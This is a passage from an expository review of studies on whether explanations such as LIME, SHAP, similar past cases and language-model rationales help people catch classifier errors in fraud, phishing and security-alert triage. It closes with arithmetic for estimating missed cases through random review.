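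Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases again with an AI's prediction and an explanation. The explanation was a LIME attribution for eight cases and a pair of similar cases from the AI's training data for the other eight. Each similar case was shown with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The researchers chose the 16 cases so that the AI was wrong on 6 of them.

From what participants said, Chen and colleagues identified three kinds of intuition, each of which can lead a person to override the AI:

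- **Intuition about the outcome.** A participant who knew that hauling private goods pays well ignored the AI's prediction for a truck driver.
- **Intuition about features.** People read the explanation and looked for something to disagree with, such as too little weight on age.
- **Intuition about the AI's limits.** People noticed signs that a particular prediction was unreliable, for example that the model had been wrong about similar cases.

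The paper groups decisions by whether the AI was right and whether the participant had been right without the AI. Adding its counts for both tasks gives the override rates.

| | With LIME | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: participant had been right alone | 31 of 78 (40%) | 38 of 78 (49%) |
| AI wrong: participant right with AI (correct override) | 16 of 78 (21%) | 34 of 78 (44%) |
| AI right: participant had been right alone | 95 of 130 (73%) | 88 of 130 (68%) |
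| AI right: participant wrong with AI (wrongful override) | 16 of 130 (12%) | 16 of 130 (12%) |

Showing people similar cases led to twice as many correct overrides as showing them LIME explanations, and the same number of wrongful ones. A useful explanation should produce this pattern. Part of the difference may come from the cases being judged, because people working alone had found the ones later shown with similar cases slightly easier.

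Almost all of the advantage seems to have come from one easily noticed warning, which was that the model had also been wrong about both similar cases. This was true of 23 of the 78 wrong predictions and none of the 130 correct ones. Participants gave the right answer for 20 of those 23, but for only 14 (25%) of the other 55 wrong predictions, hardly better than with LIME. A feature attribution can't give this warning because it doesn't use the true answers.

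Chen and colleagues also think that attributions interfere with people's own judgment. In the biography task, LIME coloured the words of the text, and one participant complained that this made them "think less". The similar cases appeared separately, so people could read the biography and form an opinion first.

In 18 instances, participants who had been right on their own accepted the AI's wrong prediction after seeing LIME's explanation. In eight of these, they said they had no strong view and deferred to the AI. In six, they found the explanation reasonable, sometimes after looking at only part of it. In the other four, they disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but followed the AI anyway. Noticing a flaw in an explanation evidently doesn't always give people enough confidence to reject the prediction.

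Participants' preferences did not match their results. Eleven preferred LIME, ten preferred similar cases, and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred LIME had done better with similar cases.

The study is small, and the researchers call their statistics exploratory. When the AI was wrong, people's accuracy fell from 40% when they worked alone to 21% when they saw its prediction with a LIME explanation. The prediction by itself could have caused that fall, because the study had no condition in which people saw the prediction without an explanation.

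### Explanations that persuade

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in all the earlier experiments where explanations had seemed to help, the AI alone was more accurate than the people using it. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with an AI and its explanations, but the AI alone reached 87.0%. The early test of SHAP with anaesthesiologists had the same pattern.

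An explanation that merely persuades people would produce this result. Suppose it makes people accept the AI's answer a percentage points more often, whether the answer is right or wrong. If there are two possible answers and the AI is right with probability q, accuracy changes by

a·q − a·(1 − q) = a(2q − 1).

When an AI is right 87% of the time, increasing the reviewer's acceptance rate by five points raises accuracy by 3.7 points, even though the reviewer catches fewer of the AI's errors. In an alert queue where only a quarter of the flags are right, the same increase lowers accuracy by 2.5 points. A persuasive explanation could therefore improve accuracy in a test with a highly accurate model but reduce it in a queue of mostly false alerts.

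Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, to rule out this kind of gain. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer reviews were positive, judge whether book reviews were positive, or answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Around 100 people completed each condition. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, so any further difference would come from the explanation. LIME highlighted influential words in the reviews, and the researchers wrote short arguments for the logic questions, based on a preparation book.

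None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over showing only the AI's answer and confidence. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights for that answer were right 88% of the time (p = 0.24). On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

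The conditions favoured careful reading. People learned after each answer whether it was right, and those judging reviews earned a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which they couldn't reach by always following the AI. Yet of roughly 330 people who saw explanations and described how they had used the AI, only 17 mentioned checking its reasoning, while 29 said they had used the highlights to read faster. Others relied on the confidence figure, as the students checking income alerts had relied on the score, and some accepted any answer with confidence above a threshold such as 85%.

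Explanations may persuade analysts to agree with the classifier even when it is wrong. This fits with Adebayo and colleagues' finding that, for images, the attribution for a wrong label can look much like the one for the right label. Both may therefore seem equally convincing. Persuasion explains the fraud experiments less well, because the analysts in them had no verdict to agree with.

The book reviews are an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book, highlights supporting its answer improved accuracy by about 5% over showing confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes on books obvious and learned to distrust it. Consistent with this, 30% of participants in the book task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer and 11% for the logic questions. The paper is not entirely consistent, because its discussion section describes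 the AI's errors on books as more strongly correlated with people's own. Still, the exception suggests that explanations are less persuasive when people can see the mistake for themselves.

The researchers also tried highlights that one of them had chosen by hand. For beer reviews, 53% of participants found these useful, compared with 38% for the equivalent LIME highlights, but accuracy did not significantly improve. The fraud analysts' accuracy did not justify their confidence with LIME either.

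### Easy decisions and checkable ones

If people resist only mistakes they can see, explanations should help more on easy cases. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, tested this with 200 people and the same kind of biography task. They measured difficulty by how much people disagreed without any AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular of the five professions, the difficulty score is

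d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8.

The score is 0 when everybody agrees and 1 when the answers are evenly split. If 80% choose the same profession, it is 0.25, the boundary the researchers used for "easy". A case also counts as easy if most people are confidently wrong.

The analysis used 14 biographies that the AI had misclassified. On the easy ones, people accepted the AI's mistake less often when they saw LIME highlights with the prediction. This advantage shrank as difficulty increased, and on the hardest biographies people with highlights accepted the mistake slightly more often than those without (p = 0.039 for the change with difficulty).

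The result is weaker than the paper's title implies. The same pattern in people's accuracy was not significant (p = 0.118). The researchers also grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard and measured how much the AI misled people in each group. They found no significant difference between people who saw highlights and people who did not. Even on easy biographies, people with highlights accepted the AI's wrong answer more often than people without AI chose that answer. At best, the explanation undid part of the harm caused by the prediction.

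The analysis covered only the AI's mistakes, so it also can't show whether highlights made people reject more of the AI's correct answers. In the terms used for alerts, r_FP and r_FN may have risen on easy cases, but the analysis did not measure w_TP or w_TN.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports a seemingly opposite result. Highlights reduced participants' overreliance on an AI that helped them solve mazes when the mazes were hard. The two findings are compatible because the tasks are hard in different ways. A complicated maze takes effort, but it has one clear solution, and an explanation that marks the route makes the AI's answer quick to check. An ambiguous biography takes no longer to read than a clear one, but the reader still can't be sure of the answer. Zhang and colleagues cite a theory by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld that explanations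 help only when they let people verify the AI's answer, which would account for both results.

Analysts can check some alerts, as people could check the mazes. An analyst who suspects that a network scan is routine can look up its source in the asset database, and an explanation that named the source would shorten the search. The telephone scam is harder to check, like an ambiguous biography, because the classifier's features don't include the call, so an explanation based on them can't show what was said.

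The maze study also found that paying people more for correct answers reduced overreliance. According to the study, people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they would gain. This explains why a clearer explanation and a larger reward can have similar effects. But a reward for accuracy isn't always enough. Bono rewarded the phishing analysts for accuracy and told them how often the agent was right, yet the agent's false all-clears still misled many of them.

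An older experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, also supports the idea that knowledge of the task matters. Feature contributions improved people's reliance on the AI in a task they knew more about, but not in one they knew less about. This is the best reason to think that explanations might work better for security and fraud analysts, who know their field, than the pessimistic results with students and online workers suggest.

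### What security professionals want

Security professionals like the idea of explanations. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners, including analysts, team leaders and developers, in 2021 and 2022 for *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. Fifteen thought that highlighting the features behind a classification would help, and sixteen thought the same about showing similar past examples. Only three had seen each type of explanation in a security tool, so most were judging something they had not used.

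Interviewees gave two main reasons for wanting explanations. Ten wanted to see whether the model was right, and nine wanted help understanding the attack. These aims can call for different information. An analyst who already believes an alert may want to know who is attacking and what to block, which a list of features doesn't show. Some interviewees feared that explanations would add to their workload, and one worried that a wrong explanation might lead an analyst to close a real attack as a false positive.

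In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov showed ten people at one security centre SHAP and LIME explanations of an alert from a neural network, which had detected the early scanning stage of an attack. For comparison, participants also saw an alert from a hand-written rule. Each explanation listed the three features with the highest scores. SHAP's were a protocol value labelled "No next header for IPv6", a packet lifetime of 254 and a window size of 0.

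One participant said that the methods pointed to values "I never would have thought of checking" and would speed up the work. But participants as a group did not think the methods saved time compared with the rule-based alert, or that the explanations were enough to base a decision on. They wanted to know about the network, earlier analyses of similar alerts and the model's past performance. Many also wanted to understand the model better, which surprised the researchers.

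An unfamiliar feature can be a real discovery or an accident of the training data, like the "state = 54" that misled the network model in Nadeem and colleagues' tutorial. Eriksson and Grov did not measure analysts' decisions, so their study doesn't show whether analysts could tell the difference.

*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 248 security professionals and interviewed 24. Participants said they would accept an AI's output even at lower accuracy if its explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. The paper presents this as an argument for better explanations. It could equally be a warning, since a less accurate classifier needs more overrides and participants were describing a reason to make fewer.

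The participants also rarely mentioned using detailed graphs of feature contributions during live work. They preferred a short summary, the main indicators of an attack and the next steps. "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations", one said. The sample may not be typical, because the researchers recruited partly through participants' contacts, but the complaint matches what analysts told Eriksson and Grov about missing context.

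These three studies recorded what people said they wanted, which was a poor guide to accuracy in the experiments by Chen and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) measures both trust and accuracy. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four styles of explanation. The study compares the styles with one another, but a single answer changes a person's accuracy for a style by 25 percentage points.

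### Explanations in live cyber defence

In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories observed what analysts did when nobody was asking them about explanations. They added SHAP charts to the software that a team of eleven analysts used to examine suspicious files, then compared the analysts' clicks recorded over 36 days before the change and 43 days after it.

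The classifier produced 2,834 alerts in that time, and the analysts promoted 17 of them for deeper investigation. Before the change, they had an older, less organised explanation and opened it for two of the nine cases they promoted. After the change, they opened the new charts for two of the eight they promoted.

The logs of the 17 cases contain no example of an analyst overruling the classifier after reading an explanation. Analysts agreed with the classifier in 15 cases, and the classifier was uncertain in another. In the remaining case, the analyst overrode a benign classification without opening the explanation.

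The paper's data are insufficient to test its claim that the charts did not improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions. The logs record whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not which was correct, and the analysis leaves out the 2,817 alerts that nobody promoted. Only one of the eleven analysts completed the questionnaire about trust, so the study has no usable measure of trust. The study does show that these analysts seldom looked at explanations.

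Nyre-Yu and colleagues think the explanation charts were a poor fit for the analysts' job, which was to judge the suspicious file rather than check the model. The analysts could inspect the file itself and had results from several other detection tools, so working out why one detector had reached its conclusion was an inefficient way to settle an alert. The charts were also in a separate program from the main dashboard, inside a menu that analysts had to expand, and some analysts had missed the training session, but the researchers consider these problems less fundamental.

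The researchers later interviewed the three people who maintained the model. Part of a maintainer's job is to find wrong predictions and correct the training data, and maintainers have more time for each case than an analyst with a queue. They were more interested in the explanations than the analysts were, but all three said that the charts didn't show the model's confidence in its prediction, and that they would find its output hard to judge without it.

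## What other information helps reviewers catch errors?

Some aids use information that feature attributions don't, such as the true outcomes of past cases or knowledge missing from the classifier's inputs. Choosing cases for review at random changes which cases a person sees.

| Aid | What it adds | Errors it could expose | Tests on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The inputs that moved the score | Mainly false alerts | Many, mostly with no clear gain in accuracy |
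| Similar past cases | How those cases turned out | False alerts, and missed cases if somebody opens them | Fraud analysts have only rated it; accuracy tests used other tasks |
| Report of weak spots | The classifier's error rate on cases of this kind | Both | None found |
| Written explanation | Background knowledge, or reasons in plain words | Both | Several, with mixed results |
| Random review | Cases the classifier passed | Missed cases | No comparison with the other aids found |

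### Similar past cases

The team behind the 2019 SHAP experiments also designed a display that compares an alert with earlier cases. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, describe a procedure that amounts to four steps:

1. Collect past cases with known outcomes.
2. Measure how far the alert is from each of them.
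3. Retrieve the k nearest cases, where the analyst chooses k.
4. Plot the alert and these neighbours as dots, with similar cases close together, and colour each neighbour by its true outcome.

If most of the nearby dots are payments that turned out to be honest, the analyst has a reason to doubt the alert.

The distance between cases a and b is

d = √( Σ_j w_j (z_aj − z_bj)² ),

where w_j is the weight given to feature j. The z values can be the features themselves or their SHAP values. Two payments can look almost identical and still get very different treatment from a model, for example if only one exceeds a $10,000 limit in its rules. Comparing SHAP values matches the alert with cases that the model scored for similar reasons.

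The researchers tested the display on a simulated analyst, whose belief that an alert is true is the share of neighbours that were truly positive, with closer neighbours counting for more:

c = Σ (y_i / d_i) ÷ Σ (1 / d_i).

Here y_i is 1 for a positive neighbour and 0 for a negative one. Suppose the nearest neighbour, at distance 1, was not a fraud, and the other two, at distances 2 and 4, were. Then c is 0.75 / 1.75 = 0.43, so the simulated analyst leans slightly towards dismissing the alert even though most of the neighbours are frauds.

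On three of four datasets, including real fraud data from a Dutch bank, ranking alerts by c mostly separated true alerts from false ones better than ranking them by the model's own score. On the fourth, census data about income, it did worse. On the fraud data, c beat the score only when it was calculated from about 20 neighbours, so showing an analyst one or two similar payments may not be enough. Distances based on SHAP values worked best on three of the datasets, including the fraud data, so SHAP may be more useful for finding comparable cases than for showing to analysts.

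The simulated analyst always reads the plot as intended, but real analysts may not. Four fraud analysts at the bank tried a dashboard with the plot, the score and the SHAP values, and rated its usefulness at 5.6 out of 7. Weerts and colleagues did not measure the analysts' decisions. The closest evidence on people is the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which showing similar cases led to twice as many correct overrides as showing LIME explanations.

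All these tests of the fraud display used alerts. The same plot could expose a missed fraud surrounded by earlier frauds, but only if somebody opened that payment. The recorded outcomes also have to be right. A bank may never discover some money laundering, and if its records count the launderers as honest, similar customers will look honest on the plot too. Weerts and colleagues recommend giving unverified cases their own colour.

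### Where the classifier tends to fail

Walraven, Adhikari and Veenman (2022), in *PERFEX*, look for the kinds of case on which a classifier does badly. Their algorithm needs labelled cases that the classifier did not train on. It splits these cases in two at every cut-off value of every feature and computes the classifier's accuracy in each part. It keeps the split with the largest difference in accuracy, provided both parts are big enough, and then repeats this within each part. The output is a short list of conditions, such as "length between 10.77 and 12.39", with the classifier's accuracy under each.

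The simplest PERFEX example has 300 points, each red or blue, with two features, x and y. Red points mostly have an x below 20 and blue points an x of 20 or more, and the classifier uses only that rule. The researchers then swapped the colours of some points with a y above 12. PERFEX split the data at y = 10.96. The classifier was 100% accurate on the 200 points at or below that value and 72% accurate on the 100 points above it. SHAP would not reveal this difference, because the classifier ignores y. The SHAP value of y is therefore zero for every point, and a reliable prediction gets the same attribution as a doubtful one with the same x.

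The report shows reviewers which doubtful predictions are worth extra checking, but they need other evidence to decide which of those are wrong. Overruling the classifier on all 100 points would correct 28 errors and introduce 72.

PERFEX can also search for groups of cases where a model has low recall, meaning it misses many of the cases it should identify. Walraven and colleagues applied it to a model that predicted how people travelled on 40,266 journeys with 91% accuracy. For one group of 4,163 journeys, which took over half an hour by public transport but no more than about half an hour by bicycle, the model identified only 7% of the public transport trips. A bank could use the same method to look for a type of payment where its model misses nearly all the fraud, but it would need labelled examples of missed fraud, which an alert queue doesn't provide.

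The method seems fairly reliable on stable data. Across five datasets and five types of classifier, the accuracy it gave for a group differed from the accuracy on new data by an average of 1.1 to 9.5 percentage points. The gap grew when the researchers shifted the data, which is a concern for fraud detection because criminals change their methods. The paper includes no test of whether people make better decisions with these reports.

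### Explaining what a post implies

A toxic post may contain no toxic words, so highlighting words won't expose it. *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested short texts that spell out what a post implies. One post tells somebody to get a boy to carry a heavy object. The explanation is that the post targets women and implies they are physically weak.

The researchers recruited 454 online workers, who each judged 30 posts on a four-level scale from "allow" to "block". A toxicity classifier had misclassified 20 of the posts, of which 10 were toxic and 10 harmless. The workers did not see the classifier's verdicts, so the experiment measures how well people judge posts that a classifier gets wrong, not how often they overrule it.

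| Explanation | Toxic posts the classifier missed | Harmless posts the classifier flagged | Easy posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% |
| Target group only | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% |
| Written by experts | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% |

Expert explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 points on the toxic posts the classifier missed and by 7.7 on the harmless ones it wrongly flagged. The machine-written explanations raised it by 2.4 points on the toxic posts but lowered it by 2.1 on the harmless ones, and overall accuracy was 61.8% with or without them. Changes of two points could easily be due to chance, since each of these percentages is based on roughly 1,100 judgments.

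GPT-3.5's explanations were correct for only six of the ten hard toxic posts, compared with nine of the ten hard harmless ones, and its mistakes could mislead people. It explained a joke about incest in Alabama as a joke about two unrelated websites. Only 40% of the people who read that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55% of those who saw none. On a post attacking transgender people, a correct explanation raised the share who judged the post correctly from 40% to 60%. Newer models should make fewer such mistakes. The researchers note that GPT-4 already got eight of the ten hard toxic posts right.

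The gains from expert explanations are probably a best case. Two of the researchers wrote them for posts they had already labelled, and the explanations of harmless posts named no target group, which largely revealed the answer. Even so, with an explanation that was always right, people recognised only 64% of the hard toxic posts as toxic. The explanations also added about four seconds to a median of 10.6 seconds per post.

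### Explanations from language models

Some language-model explanations only reword feature attributions. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, a Singapore bank gives its model the ten features with the largest SHAP values and tells it to mention no others. This is a sensible guard against invented evidence, but the text can't add any fact that the SHAP values left out.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested such texts on forecasts of a household's electricity use. The texts did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and they seemed to make readers worse at flagging unreliable predictions. The readers were language models, so this is only weak evidence about people.

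Other language models examine the case themselves and give a verdict with reasons. Bono's phishing trial is still the most direct evidence on alerts. The next table separates its results by whether the agent was right, and adds two tasks from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Each figure is the share of cases people judged correctly.

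| Task and information shown | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the agent flagged: no AI | 82% | 52% |
| Emails the agent flagged: verdict and rationale | 88% | 46% |
| Emails the agent cleared: no AI | 65% | 83% |
| Emails the agent cleared: verdict and rationale | 86% | 54% |
| Verbal logic: answer only | 63% | 28% |
| Verbal logic: answer and explanation | 89% | 48% |
| Visual puzzles: answer and explanation | 84% | 16% |
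| Visual puzzles: answer and probabilities | 76% | 38% |

Analysts accepted more of the phishing agent's all-clears, both correct and incorrect. Because 19 in 20 all-clears were correct, the share of cleared emails that analysts judged correctly rose. By these figures, the change is worthwhile unless missing a malicious email is more than about 14 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one, which may well be the case for a security team.

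The logic questions are an exception to the pattern of explanations merely persuading people, because people with explanations followed more right answers and also corrected more wrong ones. The questions came from the American law school admission test, on which Bansal and colleagues had found no gain from expert explanations. A reader can check a written argument against the question, which fits the theory that explanations help when they let people verify an answer. On the visual puzzles, where a written explanation is harder to check, people with explanations corrected the fewest errors. However, only 20 people saw each display, and the differences on the puzzles were not significant. For the logic task, the paper reports the same test statistic for error correction and overall accuracy, so one of the two is probably a mistake.

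Results on tabular data look more like those for SHAP. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people a language model's predictions about incomes and school results, the same kinds of task as in the 2019 SHAP experiments. Adding the model's explanations did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.44). With explanations, people followed the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

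In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) let people question a model about a case before deciding. None of the 58 participants was a security analyst. The 34 who judged emails improved slightly, while the 24 who judged network traffic raised the share of intrusions they caught from 59% to 75%. Part of that gain may be practice, since everyone in the network task worked alone first. When people started with a wrong answer and the model had the right one, they switched in 14 of 22 cases on emails and 14 of 20 on network traffic. They also gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one three times on emails and five times on network traffic. These counts are low partly because the model was seldom wrong (9% of its responses on emails and 13% on network traffic). In the email task, definite wording made the odds that people followed the model's advice nearly five times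 as high.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* has the most favourable results on security alerts. Accuracy was 65% with a confidence display, 71% with a written rationale, 78% with statements of what would have changed the verdict, and 82% with a display combining confidence and a rationale. But the study had no condition without an explanation and did not report results separately for right and wrong recommendations, so it can't show whether people caught more of the AI's errors.

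A persuasive rationale could do more harm the more often the model is wrong. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model working without human reviewers closed about 90% of false alerts, but it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which it had been shown evidence of an attack. An analyst who read a convincing reason for closing the alerts with attack evidence might well agree.

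Showing reviewers evidence against the AI's recommendation, as well as evidence for it, may help them catch errors. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes an algorithm that chooses which of a language model's analyses to show. On income and reoffending predictions, it chose analyses that contradicted the AI's recommendation more often when the recommendation was wrong.

### Random review of unflagged cases

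Microsoft's phishing product closes the emails that its agent classifies as harmless, so analysts normally don't see them. An organisation can have people review a random sample of everything the classifier passed. This finds few harmful cases for the effort, as the earlier arithmetic showed, but it also lets the organisation estimate how many the classifier misses.

The Singapore bank's model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and its analysts can investigate about 100. Suppose the model scores 25,000 cases and flags 100 each week, and the analysts also check 20 random unflagged cases. If they find 4 money mules among the 1,000 unflagged cases they check over 50 weeks, the estimated rate of missed cases is 0.4%. Applied to the 24,900 cases left unflagged each week, that rate gives about 100 missed mules a week.

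Four is a small number, so the estimate needs a confidence interval. The usual formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for rare events. Wilson's interval is better:

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.004, n = 1,000 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16% to 1.02%, or from 39 to 255 missed mules a week. The bank reports that analysts confirm 89% of the alerts they review, which would be 89 mules a week. On these invented sample results, the bank catches about 47% of all the mules it scores (range 26% to 70%). The confirmation rate would be 89% at either end of that range.

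A sample with no missed cases can also show how many the classifier might be missing. In Bono's random sample of 93 reported emails, the agent cleared 82, none of them malicious. If a share p of all cleared emails were malicious, the chance of finding none in 82 would be (1 − p)^82, which falls below 5% once p exceeds 3.6%. The sample can't rule out that one cleared email in 28 is malicious. At that rate, a company with 1,000 reports a week would miss about 30 malicious emails a week.

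These calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every harmful case in the sample. If reviewers recognise only half, the true number of missed cases is about twice the estimate. In Bono's results, analysts often accepted the agent's false all-clears, which is a good reason to hide the classifier's verdict and explanation during random review. Mixing the sampled cases into the ordinary queue without labels would also stop reviewers from assuming that those cases are harmless. A reviewer who wrongly flagged 1% of the bank's harmless cases would report about ten false finds alongside the four real ones, so a second person should confirm each find.

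The bank could find more misses with the same effort by sampling more heavily just below the alert threshold, as long as it corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling. It could then add confirmed misses to a display of past cases or a PERFEX report, but at four a year it would take a long time to learn which kinds of customer the model misses.
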